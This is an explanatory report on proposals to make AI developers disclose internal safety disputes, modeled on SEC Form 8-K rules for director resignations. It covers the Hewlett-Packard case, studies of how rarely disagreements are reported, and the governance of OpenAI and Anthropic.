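# Mandatory disclosure of governance disputes at AI developers, modeled on securities rules

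## How AI developers are governed and what securities filings do

Mandatory disclosure of governance disputes legally requires a company to make public certain conflicts among the people who direct or formally oversee it. Under US securities law, for example, a listed company must tell investors when a director resigns over a disagreement with it, and must briefly describe the disagreement.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also had leadership conflicts, some of them about safety. Investors have an interest in hearing about these conflicts, and arguably so do people who own no shares but would live with the consequences if a dangerous model went wrong. This raises the question of whether the law should require developers to disclose disputes over safety to the public, much as listed companies must disclose some boardroom disputes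 to investors.

### Boards, directors and their duties

A corporation's board of directors has final authority over its business. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the *General Corporation Law* places the management of every corporation under its board's direction unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors leave the daily work to officers, meaning the chief executive, the chief financial officer and other senior managers, whom the board ordinarily hires and can fire. One person may be both a director and an officer, and chief executives often sit on the board that supervises them. Shareholders own the company but do not run it. Their main power is to elect directors and, in most cases, to remove them by majority vote.

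Directors control a business that belongs largely to other people, so the law gives them a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. In Delaware this consists of a duty of loyalty, which requires good faith and forbids directors to use their position for private gain, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Directors owe both duties to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the state's official explainer, *The Delaware Way*. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. On the duty of care, a judge will typically intervene only for gross negligence.

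Suppose one director of a conventional company thinks a new AI model needs two more months of testing, and the others want to release it now. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to break the law for profit and requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying it. But among legal and ethical options, directors must choose the one they think will do best for the stockholders, and the majority's view of the release date is an ordinary business judgment. The board votes, the objecting director loses, and a court would have little reason to review the decision.

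### Why outsiders rarely see a board's conflicts

The public would learn very little about a board vote. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors present at a meeting acts for the whole board, and an officer records the proceedings in a book that the corporation keeps. A director may resign at any time by notifying the corporation and need not give a reason.

Directors also have personal reasons to keep quiet. In the law article *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov point first to legal risk. Two Delaware decisions in 2013 left directors unsure whether resigning in protest could make them personally liable for abandoning their duties. Other companies may also see a protesting director as a troublemaker and not offer them a board seat. Friendships with the colleagues who would face scrutiny and the director's own pay are further reasons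 to stay silent.

Privately held start-ups disclose less to the public, but their large investors are better informed than most shareholders. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which venture capital firms fund a risky young company in return for board seats and preferred shares that carry extra rights. These investors know about disputes among directors because their own representatives attend the board meetings. OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, in which the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and he returned within days, was an exception because it happened in public view. Fan and Nguyen observe that companies typically deal with such disputes privately.

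A person who buys a few shares on a stock exchange has no representative at the meeting. For that person, securities law provides filings.

### What a listed company must tell investors

A registrant is a company that must file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually because its shares are publicly traded. Registrants file annual and quarterly reports. When news is too important to wait for the next one, they file Form 8-K, a short public report generally due within four business days of the event.

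The SEC specifies in advance which events require a company to file a Form 8-K. Its bulletin for ordinary investors, *How to Read an 8-K*, lists the main ones, including bankruptcy, a change in who controls the company, the departure of its auditor and the discovery that past financial statements are unreliable. Item 5.02 covers directors and senior officers who leave or arrive, and includes the rule on directors who leave over a disagreement. A company may also use the form to report other events it thinks are important.

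These events are generally "material", meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider them important in making an investment decision. Because the test concerns a hypothetical investor, it does not depend on what the company's managers find important or what would interest a journalist. The SEC has in effect decided that some events are material by putting them on the list, but companies must still judge others themselves. The bulletin gives the example of a long-term lease, which a company must report if it is material and outside the ordinary course of its business. A retail chain that rents one more store would generally not have to file a report.

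Securities rules require disclosure because people inside a company know more about it than the people who own it, a gap economists call information asymmetry. An investor without that inside knowledge may pay too much for shares, or keep them when insiders already expect trouble. A related rule, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), generally requires a company that gives material information to market professionals to give it to the public at the same time.

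This reasoning applies well to conflict among directors. Eckstein and Granov argue that a director who leaves and publicly explains why alerts shareholders to a problem they could not have found for themselves. Some shareholders sell, the share price falls, and management comes under pressure to fix whatever the director objected to. The argument depends equally on shareholders learning of the problem and on their holding an asset whose price turns their reaction into pressure on the company.

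### The forms of governance at AI developers

Some AI developers are ordinary listed companies, such as Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company and went public in June 2026. As is standard, their shareholders elect the board, and the directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders.

Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company whose public shareholders elect its board. The people who run a laboratory owned by such a company can have a serious argument about safety without any of the parent company's directors taking part.

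OpenAI and Anthropic have each chosen a less common legal form, the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than the investors' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC to sell shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

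In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter to explain the difference between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation. In Gadinis's view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. However, experts told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried, that the mechanisms Anthropic describes in its filings leave the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. There is also little experience to go on, since few public benefit corporations have listed their shares, and those that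 have, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than the AI developers.

Both companies have added a further layer, a body outside the ordinary shareholder vote that chooses directors.

OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation has this power even though it is a minority shareholder. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it owned 26% of the company when the present arrangement took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. The two boards had mostly the same members.

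The arrangement could proceed only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not object, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what Delaware obtained in return. Under one commitment, directors of the for-profit company must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and may not consider the stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain, in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), ranks this commitment as the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states secured. Under another commitment, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not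 be a director of the for-profit company, though he attends that company's board meetings as an observer.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and serving as a trustee does not make someone a director. The co-founders, through a company of their own, hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

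The OpenAI committee and the Anthropic trust are both safety bodies, meaning committees, trusts or nonprofit boards with a formal role in a developer's safety decisions. The securities rule on disagreements was written with a single, shareholder-elected board in mind. A governance dispute is a conflict about how a company is run among those who direct or formally oversee it. At these two developers, such a dispute could arise between the board and the safety body, or within the safety body.

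### Investors and the public

Shareholders are told about some boardroom conflicts because their money is at stake and they cannot see inside the company. The same reasoning seems to extend to safety. People outside a frontier developer cannot see inside it either, and if its models can cause serious harm, their safety is at stake whether or not they own shares. Delaware law partly recognises this in OpenAI's case. The state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". OpenAI has agreed to give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but this notice goes to only one official and would presumably not cover a disagreement that led to no such change.

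The securities rule, by contrast, applies according to where a company gets its money, not how risky its models are. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI is still private. It submitted confidential paperwork for a listing in June, but said it was in no hurry because some things it wants to do are "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). If a director resigned from each company now over the same safety concern, Anthropic would have to report the disagreement to investors and OpenAI would not.

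Listing every frontier developer on a stock exchange would not close the gap, because materiality depends on what matters to investors rather than to the public. Two directors might object to releasing a model because tests of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon were inconclusive. Even if the majority approved the release, the model sold well and the share price rose, a reasonable investor might find the objection important, since an accident would bring lawsuits and drive customers away. To that extent, the interests of investors and the public overlap. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Other people bear any harm beyond that, and the share price need not reflect it. Conversely, a dispute over the price of an acquisition may matter a great deal to investors without affecting anyone's safety.

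A second difficulty is that the public could not act on the information as shareholders can. In Eckstein and Granov's account, shareholders put pressure on a company by selling their shares, but a member of the public who learns that a director resigned over safety testing has nothing to sell. The news would have to reach someone with a different kind of leverage, such as a regulator, an attorney general, a large customer or the developer's own staff, and these would not all need the same facts. A regulator might want confidential access to the test results that the directors argued about. An employee deciding whether to raise a similar worry might only need to know that a director had already done so.

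## What US rules require when a director leaves over a disagreement

An employee at a listed developer could learn of a director's objection from a Form 8-K if the director left the board because of it. Item 5.02(a) of the form applies when a director leaves over a disagreement with the company, and requires the company to describe the disagreement. Such a filing is called a disagreement report here. Item 5.02(b) covers almost every other departure of a director, and the departure of certain senior officers. It requires the company to disclose only that the person left and when.

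A departure is quiet if the company reports it without mentioning a disagreement, whether or not there was one. The company decides which paragraph of the rule applies, and the SEC does not review that decision before the filing becomes public.

### When a company must describe the disagreement

The SEC set out the test in *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), an enforcement order against the computer maker. A company must describe a disagreement if a director has resigned because of it, one of its executive officers knows of it, and it concerns any matter relating to the company's "operations, policies or practices". The same rule applies when a director refuses to stand for re-election because of such a disagreement. The company must also file under Item 5.02(a) when shareholders remove a director for cause, which usually means misconduct.

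The duty begins when a director leaves, so the company has nothing to report if a director objects, loses the vote and stays on the board, however serious the objection. When a director does leave, the rule applies if the company believes the disagreement caused the departure "in whole or in part". It would therefore cover a director who left because they were tired of the job and also opposed a product launch.

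The condition about executive officers protects companies from liability for motives a director kept private. Executive officers are the president, the heads of the main business units and functions, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Outside directors, who have no management job, usually do not count. If a departing director explains the real reason only to outside directors, and none of them tells management, the company can lawfully report the departure without mentioning the disagreement.

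Item 5.02(a) covers a broad range of disagreements. A dispute over how long to test an AI model before release would seem to concern a developer's operations, and probably its policies. The rule has no separate test of materiality, so a company may not withhold a dispute because investors would find it unimportant. In *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2004), which introduced the present rule, the SEC explained that the events it was adding were "unquestionably or presumptively" significant enough to report promptly.

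It can be harder to tell when a director has left. The SEC's staff answer recurring questions like this in a set of interpretations (SEC, 2017), last updated in June 2024. Most of the answers below concern Item 5.02(b), but a resignation is the same event under both paragraphs.

| What happens | Must the company file? | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| A director says aloud that she has decided to resign | Yes | When she says so |
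| A director says she is considering resigning | No | It does not start |
| A director gives notice that he will resign if the majority shareholder sells its shares | Yes | When he gives notice |
| The company decides not to nominate a director again | No | It does not start |
| A director who hears of that decision then resigns | Yes | When she gives notice |
| A director refuses to stand again, whether or not the company had offered a nomination | Yes | When he tells the company |
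| A director offers to resign only because company policy requires it, for instance at retirement age | Yes, if the board accepts | When the board accepts |

SEC staff say a company must report a director's notice of a decision to resign, but need not report discussion of a possible resignation. Which of the two has occurred depends, they say, on the facts of each case. To avoid confusion, they suggest that a board require its members to give this notice directly to the corporate secretary.

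The answer on nominations has a larger effect because directors usually serve fixed terms. A board that wants to remove a dissenter can wait for the annual meeting and not renominate them. If the dissenter serves out the term, the company does not have to file a Form 8-K or address whether there was a disagreement.

Changes within the board can go unreported too. In one example, a board appointed a director to its audit committee and moved her to the compensation committee three months later. SEC staff saw no need for a new report, provided the company had not planned the move when it appointed her. By the same reasoning, a listed developer could remove a dissenting director from a safety committee without filing a report under Item 5.02, as long as the director stayed on the board.

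### The filing and the director's reply

Suppose the director who wanted two more months of testing sits on the board of a listed developer. She loses the vote on a Thursday, tells the chief executive that she cannot support the release, and resigns.

The company has four business days to file Form 8-K. *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that day one is the first business day after the event. If a director resigns on a Thursday, the form is due the following Wednesday unless a federal holiday intervenes. If the company files its annual or quarterly report within those four days, it may put the disclosure there instead.

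Item 5.02 does not allow a company extra time to report a director's departure, even if the director left over something dangerous. Some other items on the form are more flexible. For example, a company may delay reporting a serious cyberattack if the US Attorney General determines that publishing the report would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

In the report, the company gives the date of the resignation, names any board committees the director served on, and briefly describes the circumstances of the disagreement that it believes led her to leave. It does not have to publish the test results, the minutes or the number of votes on each side. But if she has written to the company about why she is leaving, it must file that correspondence as an exhibit. Investors can therefore read a director's reasons in her own words if she puts them in a resignation letter.

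The company must also give her a copy of its disclosure no later than the day it files, and let her reply with a response letter stating whether she agrees with the disclosure and, if not, where she disagrees. The company must file her letter publicly, as an amendment to the original Form 8-K, within two business days of receiving it.

The departing director has no right to see the company's account in advance or to veto it, and she may first read it on the same day as the public. WilmerHale notes that documents in EDGAR, the SEC's online filing system, become public within seconds of acceptance, and that online services immediately email subscribers who follow the company. She doesn't have to reply, but if she doesn't, the company's brief description may be the only account that investors get.

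### Departures that need no explanation

If the company had reported the same resignation under Item 5.02(b), it would not have had to describe the dispute, send her a copy or invite a response letter. The director's protections all depend on the company first acknowledging a disagreement.

Officers who resign over a disagreement have none of the protections that Item 5.02(a) gives directors. Their departures fall under Item 5.02(b), which covers the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and the "named executive officers", a group that the SEC defines mainly by pay. If the chief operating officer of a listed developer resigns because she believes the company is neglecting safety, the company only has to report that she has left and when. If a chief executive also sits on the board and gives up that seat because of a disagreement, Item 5.02(a) applies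 to his resignation from the board.

SEC staff interpretations at least make it difficult to hide an officer's departure. A company that takes away its chief operating officer's responsibilities must report a termination, even if the officer keeps the title and remains an employee. If a company dismisses a named executive officer with several months' notice, the four-day reporting period starts when it gives notice. A company may sometimes delay reporting a new officer's appointment until it announces the appointment publicly, but it may not delay reporting the predecessor's departure.

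The SEC's proposal of 13 November 2026, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would reduce the number of officers covered. It would simplify what companies must publish about executive pay and amend forms including Form 8-K. The named executive officers now include everyone who served as chief executive or finance chief during the year and the three best-paid other executive officers. The proposal would keep only the chief executive and the finance chief, so most companies would have two named officers instead of five, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

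This could matter at an AI developer, where a chief scientist or head of research may be an executive officer and among the best paid. Today the company must report that person's exit if its latest pay disclosure named them. Under the proposal, it generally would not have to, because research chiefs are not among the officers that Item 5.02(b) lists by role. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that companies might still announce important departures for business reasons or to comply with Regulation FD. The existing requirements remain in force while the SEC takes comments. If the SEC adopted the change in 2027, companies that report by calendar year would first have to follow the new pay rules in the documents they send shareholders in 2029.

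### The rule before 2004

Until 2004, a company had to disclose a disagreement with a departing director only if the director had written a letter describing it and asking the company to make it public. The company then summarised the letter and could add its own version if it thought the director's was wrong or incomplete.

The old rule was of little use when a director preferred to leave quietly, because the company then had no duty to explain. The rule also let a director bargain with the company by agreeing not to send the letter.

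In June 2002, the SEC proposed broadening Form 8-K, which then covered only nine events. Companies could often delay other important news until their next quarterly or annual report. The following month, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 409 requires listed companies to disclose, as the SEC specifies, material changes in their finances or operations "on a rapid and current basis".

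The SEC received about 85 comment letters on its proposal, which set a deadline of two business days and automatically gave two more to companies that asked. Some commenters supported two days, while others wanted as many as ten. The SEC settled on four business days with no extension and published the final rule in March 2004 as Release 33-8400. The rule took effect on 23 August that year.

The new rule required a company to describe a disagreement behind a director's departure if one of its executive officers knew about it, even if the director had not asked it to. The company no longer needed a letter from the director before publishing its account, and the director could now write one in response.

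Companies also had to report departures in which nobody had mentioned a disagreement. FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K*, a guide to the reform, lists the exit of any director for any reason among the additions, along with the exits of senior officers. Before this change, a director could leave mid-term and investors might not hear of it for months. Reporting the departure at least lets journalists and shareholders know that someone has gone, so they can ask why.

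### The Hewlett-Packard case

A resignation less than two years later tested the new rule. In January 2006, Hewlett-Packard (HP) began an investigation to find out who was telling journalists about its board meetings. By April, investigators had tentatively concluded that a long-standing director was the source of a press article. According to the SEC's order, the basis for most of this account, HP's chairman consulted the chief executive, the company's lawyers and the head of the audit committee, then decided to take the findings to the full board.

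Thomas Perkins, a venture capitalist on the board who was not the source of the leak, thought this was a mistake. He chaired the committee that nominated directors and evaluated how the board worked. He believed that he and the chairman had agreed to speak to the leaker privately, get a promise that it would not happen again, and tell the other directors that the matter was closed without naming the person.

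The board met at 12:30 p.m. on 18 May 2006. The head of the audit committee presented the findings, and after some discussion the directors learned which of them was the source. That director explained himself and left the room. During about 90 minutes of argument, Perkins repeatedly said that someone should have warned his colleague "off-line". He also doubted that a fairly minor offence justified asking a director who had done a great deal for HP to resign.

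The directors voted by secret ballot to ask their colleague to resign. When the general counsel announced the result, Perkins repeated his objections to the process, resigned and walked out at about 2 p.m. The director they had asked to resign refused to do so at that time.

HP filed its Form 8-K on Monday 22 May, two days before the deadline. It filed under Item 5.02(b) and attached a press release that announced Perkins's resignation without giving the circumstances. HP's executives knew they had to describe a disagreement over operations, policies or practices. On the advice of the general counsel and outside lawyers, the company had concluded that Perkins had merely disagreed with the chairman, which did not qualify.

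This defence had some basis in the rule's wording. Item 5.02(a) refers to a disagreement "with the registrant", meaning the company, and directors can fall out for reasons unrelated to how the company is run. Perkins also had a personal grievance, since he thought the chairman had broken an agreement with him.

The SEC rejected the defence. It found that Perkins had resigned over the decisions to present the findings to the full board and to ask the director to resign. The board had made the second decision by majority vote, so it is hard to describe it as the chairman's alone. The SEC held that both decisions concerned important matters of corporate governance and HP's policies for handling sensitive information, and that the disagreement was therefore about the company's operations, policies or practices.

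HP's choice of Item 5.02(b) also deprived Perkins of the right to receive a copy of the disclosure and respond to it. The company published more about his resignation only on 6 September, three and a half months after its first filing, when both Perkins and the SEC's staff had begun to question whether it had disclosed enough. If Perkins had not pressed the matter, an outsider would probably not have discovered that the filing was incomplete.

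HP settled the case on 23 May 2007 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to cease and desist from violating Section 13(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires listed companies to file accurate reports, and a related Form 8-K rule. Linda Chatman Thomsen, the SEC's enforcement director, said in the press release on the settlement that a dispute serious enough to make a director resign "may have far-reaching ramifications for the company" (SEC, 2007).

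HP did not have to pay a fine, but this does not necessarily show that the SEC was lenient. In 2007, the SEC could not fine an ordinary listed company in this type of administrative proceeding and would have had to sue in federal court. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC the power to impose fines in these proceedings, so a company that did the same today could be fined without a court trial.

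The SEC did not have to prove that anyone at HP intended to deceive investors, which lawyers call "scienter". It relied on *SEC v. Savoy*, a 1978 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, under which Section 13(a) does not require proof of scienter. It was therefore no defence that HP had consulted lawyers.

No court has reviewed the SEC's reasoning in the HP case, because HP settled. The SEC's staff nevertheless included it in their published interpretations in April 2008, where they treat a disagreement with "the process chosen by the Chairman and other board members" as one that a company must disclose. A purely personal feud would still fall outside Item 5.02(a). But Perkins had objected to how the board disciplined one of its own members, which had little to do with HP's products. If that objection concerned policy or practice, a dispute over testing an AI developer's main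 product would be hard to exclude.

### Comment letters and the right to raise money quickly

The SEC can question a filing without bringing a case. Its staff review companies' filings and send comment letters asking them to explain or correct something. The company replies in writing, and the SEC later publishes the exchange.

*Director Resignations* (Jenkins, 2025) describes one such exchange with Klotho Neurosciences, a small company that wanted to use Form S-3. This short registration form lets a company sell new securities quickly by relying on reports it has already filed, but only if it filed them on time. SEC staff asked whether Klotho had reported a director's resignation late.

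The director, Edward Cong Wang, had resigned by email on Sunday 25 August 2024, and Klotho filed its Form 8-K on Friday 30 August. If the filing period started on Sunday, the report was due on Thursday and was one day late. Klotho replied that it had contacted Wang on Monday to confirm the resignation and to ask whether he would use his contractual right to name a successor. He answered that day that he would not. In Klotho's view, the resignation became final only then, and the report was on time. The company had already filed an amendment in July 2025 to change the resignation date from Sunday to Monday.

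The staff made no further comment on the point, but that does not mean they approved. Under their own interpretations, the filing period starts when a director gives notice of a decision to resign, even if the resignation is conditional or the company has not yet accepted it. Wang's email on Sunday looks like such notice. Still, the exchange shows that the staff compared the date of a resignation with the date of a filing and tied the answer to something the company wanted. They asked when Wang had resigned, which is easier to establish from documents than the reason for a resignation.

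In May 2026, the SEC proposed a milder penalty for late reports. A company could keep its access to Form S-3 after one late report in 12 months if it filed within seven calendar days of the deadline (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, 2026). According to Orrick's *Registered Offering Reform* (2026), this matches the staff's current practice. A one-day delay like the one the staff suspected at Klotho would then not affect a company's access to Form S-3, if it was the company's only late report in that period.

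The same proposal would let companies use Form S-3 as soon as they become subject to the SEC's reporting rules. Under the existing rules, a newly listed company such as Anthropic must first file reports for about a year. AI developers need a lot of capital, so earlier access to the form would be valuable to them, and they would have more to lose by repeatedly filing late. But the incentive mainly encourages companies to file on time, and a timely report can still be incomplete, as HP's report on Perkins was, even though HP filed it two days before the deadline.

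Another proposal from May 2026 would allow companies to report their finances every six months instead of every quarter. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026), the proposal would otherwise leave the reporting framework the same. A company that chose this option would file one interim report a year instead of three, so investors would depend more on Form 8-K for news between reports.

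### Lawsuits over misleading filings

Investors who lose money because of a misleading report can sue the company for fraud under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on deception in securities trading, and the SEC can bring fraud cases too. Either must prove that the company misled investors deliberately or recklessly, which the SEC did not have to prove against HP. Investors must also show that the deception caused their loss.

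In the 2004 reform, the SEC shielded companies from fraud liability for failing to file certain Form 8-K reports on time, because companies worried about making difficult judgments within four days. The protection covers events such as signing or ending a major contract, but not the departure of a director. Mondaq's *Accelerated and Expanded Form 8-K Disclosure* explains that the protection lasts only until the company's next periodic report is due, and does not extend to false statements or material omissions in a report the company did file.

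Fraud law is difficult to apply when a company reports a director's resignation but conceals a disagreement, because the reported facts, such as the resignation and its date, are true. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a failure to disclose required information does not by itself violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements. Investors must identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading. They could argue that a company implies there was no disagreement when it reports a resignation under Item 5.02(b), since that paragraph excludes departures over disagreements. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument.

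Investors would have an easier claim if the company had just sold shares using Form S-3. According to WilmerHale's guide, most Form 8-K reports, including those under Item 5.02, automatically become part of a company's active registration statements. People who bought shares in the offering can sue the company over those statements without proving intent, including for omitting a material fact that the rules required it to state. They would have to show that the disagreement was material, although Item 5.02(a) itself has no materiality requirement.

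Companies take a greater risk when they volunteer an explanation. Item 5.02(b) does not require a reason, but the SEC's general rules forbid a company to omit material facts if the omission would make its statements misleading. If a listed developer announced that a director had resigned to spend more time with her family, when its chief executive knew she had left over safety testing, investors could cite a specific false statement in court.

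## How often disagreements are reported and how they go unreported

Large US companies almost never report that a director left over a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings made by S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 3,825 reported the departure of a director or senior executive, and only four of those 3,825, about 0.1%, mentioned a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices.

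Many of the people in the other 3,821 cases simply retired, so the lack of a reported disagreement does not show that the company hid one. But there is evidence that some quiet departures conceal something, and companies and directors have several ways to keep a dispute out of a filing.

### How rare disagreement reports are

The 0.1% figure understates how often companies report disagreements with directors, because Eckstein and Granov counted directors and senior executives together. They included executives because executives, like directors, know things that shareholders cannot see. But companies do not have to explain an executive's departure, so those filings would rarely mention a disagreement even if every company followed the rule. If directors accounted for half of the 3,825 filings, the rate for directors would be about 0.2%.

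The four filings cover twelve directors, because several resigned together. Counting people instead of filings would give a rate of roughly 0.3%, assuming each of the other filings concerned one person.

The choice of companies probably lowers the figure too. Eckstein and Granov studied companies that were in the index at the time of their research, which leaves out any that had failed, merged or shrunk since 2016. Conflict may well be more common at such companies. In *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (2010), Dewally and Peck studied resignations that reached the press between 1990 and 2003. Seven of the companies in their sample left the stock exchange within about six months, and Dewally and Peck had classed all seven resignations as related to a conflict.

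Earlier studies found higher rates. *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found a disclosed disagreement in about 1.6% of its sample of independent directors who resigned between 2004 and 2012, according to Eckstein and Granov. Independent directors have no job at the company or other close ties to it. The later study also included executives, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since its four filings would make up 1.6% of directors' departures only if those departures accounted for just 250 of its 3,825 filings. The two studies cover different companies and years, however, so they do not establish that reporting has declined.

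Cassandra Marshall counted 278 departures over disagreements from 1994 to 2006. Eckstein and Granov estimate that these made up around 5% of all resignations, but the true share was probably lower because they divided Marshall's count for thirteen years by their own count of resignations for only the last six. They also found those resignations partly by searching for the phrase "Item 5.02", which companies did not use before the 2004 reform.

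That reform seems to have led companies to report more disputes. The University of Alabama's *Boardroom Brawls* describes a study by the finance professors Agrawal and Chen of 181 board disputes between 1995 and 2006 that ended with at least one director leaving. Dewally and Peck cite an earlier version with 168 resignations, more than 42% of them in 2005 and 2006, the first two full years under the new rule. An even spread would have put about 17% in those two years. Directors may also have become more willing to quarrel after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but an increase this large suggests that companies had left many disputes unreported before the reform.

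Nobody has counted the disagreements that companies still do not report. Eckstein and Granov think there must be many, because a board seat is desirable and few people would give one up without a reason. In 2023, directors of S&P 500 companies earned $321,220 on average. But age is a common reason for leaving even a well-paid job. A CFA Institute (2017) digest of research on independent directors notes that most departures are predictable and are often retirements. Hidden disagreements are more likely among the significant minority of surprise departures.

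### The four reported disagreements

The largest of the four cases was at Williams, a pipeline company, where six directors, including the chairman, resigned together in 2016 after failing to remove the chief executive, Alan Armstrong. They had voted for a $20 billion takeover by another energy company, which Armstrong opposed. The takeover collapsed the same week they resigned. The share price fell by almost 6% in the week after the resignations. Williams then brought in more independent directors, and the price rose by nearly 50% over the following months. Because the takeover collapsed at the same time, it is hard to say how much the directors' protest affected the share price in either period.

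In 2017, four directors left Bio-Rad Laboratories, which makes scientific research equipment. The company said they left because of disagreements with management over "executive personnel and corporate governance matters". It did not elaborate, and none of the directors published a response. Within days, Bio-Rad announced that it would propose three new independent directors.

The case closest to a safety dispute took place at PG&E, a California utility that went bankrupt after its equipment caused wildfires, some of them fatal. Governor Gavin Newsom demanded a new board and better safety policies, and ten directors resigned in 2020. Only one, Dominique Mielle, resigned in protest, objecting to how PG&E was carrying out the governor's plan and to its decision to retain a particular consulting firm. PG&E filed Mielle's letter as an exhibit.

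Steven Shulman resigned from the board of Walgreens Boots Alliance, the pharmacy company, in 2022. Walgreens had decided that he did not qualify as an independent director, so the board had excluded him from several meetings. Shulman wrote that this kept him from fulfilling his duties to shareholders and he felt compelled to tell them of his frustration.

Eckstein and Granov conclude that companies reported disagreements only after the public already knew about them, so the filings added little. Their evidence comes mainly from two of the four cases. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the Williams resignations one day before the company's filing, and investors in PG&E had known for weeks that its directors would be leaving. For Bio-Rad, they cite earlier governance problems, including a whistleblower retaliation case, but do not show that the four directors' own dispute was public. They mention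 no earlier publicity about Shulman's complaint.

Even at PG&E, investors who knew that the board would leave did not necessarily know why one director objected. Eckstein and Granov note that Mielle's departure attracted little media attention, so investors probably learned something from the letter that they had not read elsewhere.

A company's first account can also be wrong or incomplete. In May 2025, the retailer Kohl's said that a director's recent departure was related to a disagreement with the company. *Kohl's board fight spills into the open with director departure* (Meier, 2025) called this an abrupt change from the company's position a day earlier. A researcher who relied only on the first statement would have recorded no disagreement.

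### What happens at the companies directors leave

Since researchers cannot observe private disagreements, some have studied what happens to companies after directors leave. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) used data on directors and companies to predict when independent directors would leave, then examined the unexpected departures. After these departures, the companies' shares and operating results did worse, and the companies were more likely to restate earnings they had already published. An earlier version of the study, *The dark side of outside directors*, also found a higher risk of extreme falls in the share price and of class action lawsuits for securities fraud.

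Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested whether the departures had caused these problems, for example by leaving managers with less supervision. They compared them with deaths in office, which are unrelated to a company's prospects. The comparison suggested that the other directors had left because they expected trouble, and that their absence was not the main cause of it.

This is good evidence that surprise departures contain information investors lack, but weaker evidence of hidden disagreements. A director who expects a bad year may leave to protect their reputation or avoid the extra work, without having objected to anything the company did. Item 5.02(a) does not require the company to report that motive.

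Bar-Hava and colleagues studied the reasons directors give for resigning. They found that well-regarded directors were more likely to resign, as were directors of companies that later performed poorly, and that directors seemed to hide their motives behind harmless explanations that nobody could check. In another version of the study, *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, they linked vague or missing explanations to poor company results both before and after the resignation. Share prices fell when these resignations became public, but generally by less than the later results justified, so the harmless explanations may have partly misled investors.

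Dewally and Peck reached a more reassuring conclusion. They compared 52 director resignations announced in the press with 52 unannounced departures. In half of the announcements, the director gave a reason such as health, family or other work. These directors, whom they called the "busy" group, were mostly active professionals who probably were busy. The directors who left without an announcement were around 65, had usually served for a long time and mostly appeared to be retiring. Their companies' results had been improving.

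The other 26 announcements formed a "conflict" group. About a quarter of them gave no reason, and Dewally and Peck included these because investors had reacted badly to the silence. Directors in this group were in their mid-fifties, often worked in finance, and tended to sit on the committees that oversee accounts or executive pay. The boards they left were smaller and less independent, and the chief executive was more likely to chair them. Sales and profits at the companies had recently fallen, and accounting adjustments had increased in a way that can mean managers are inflating earnings.

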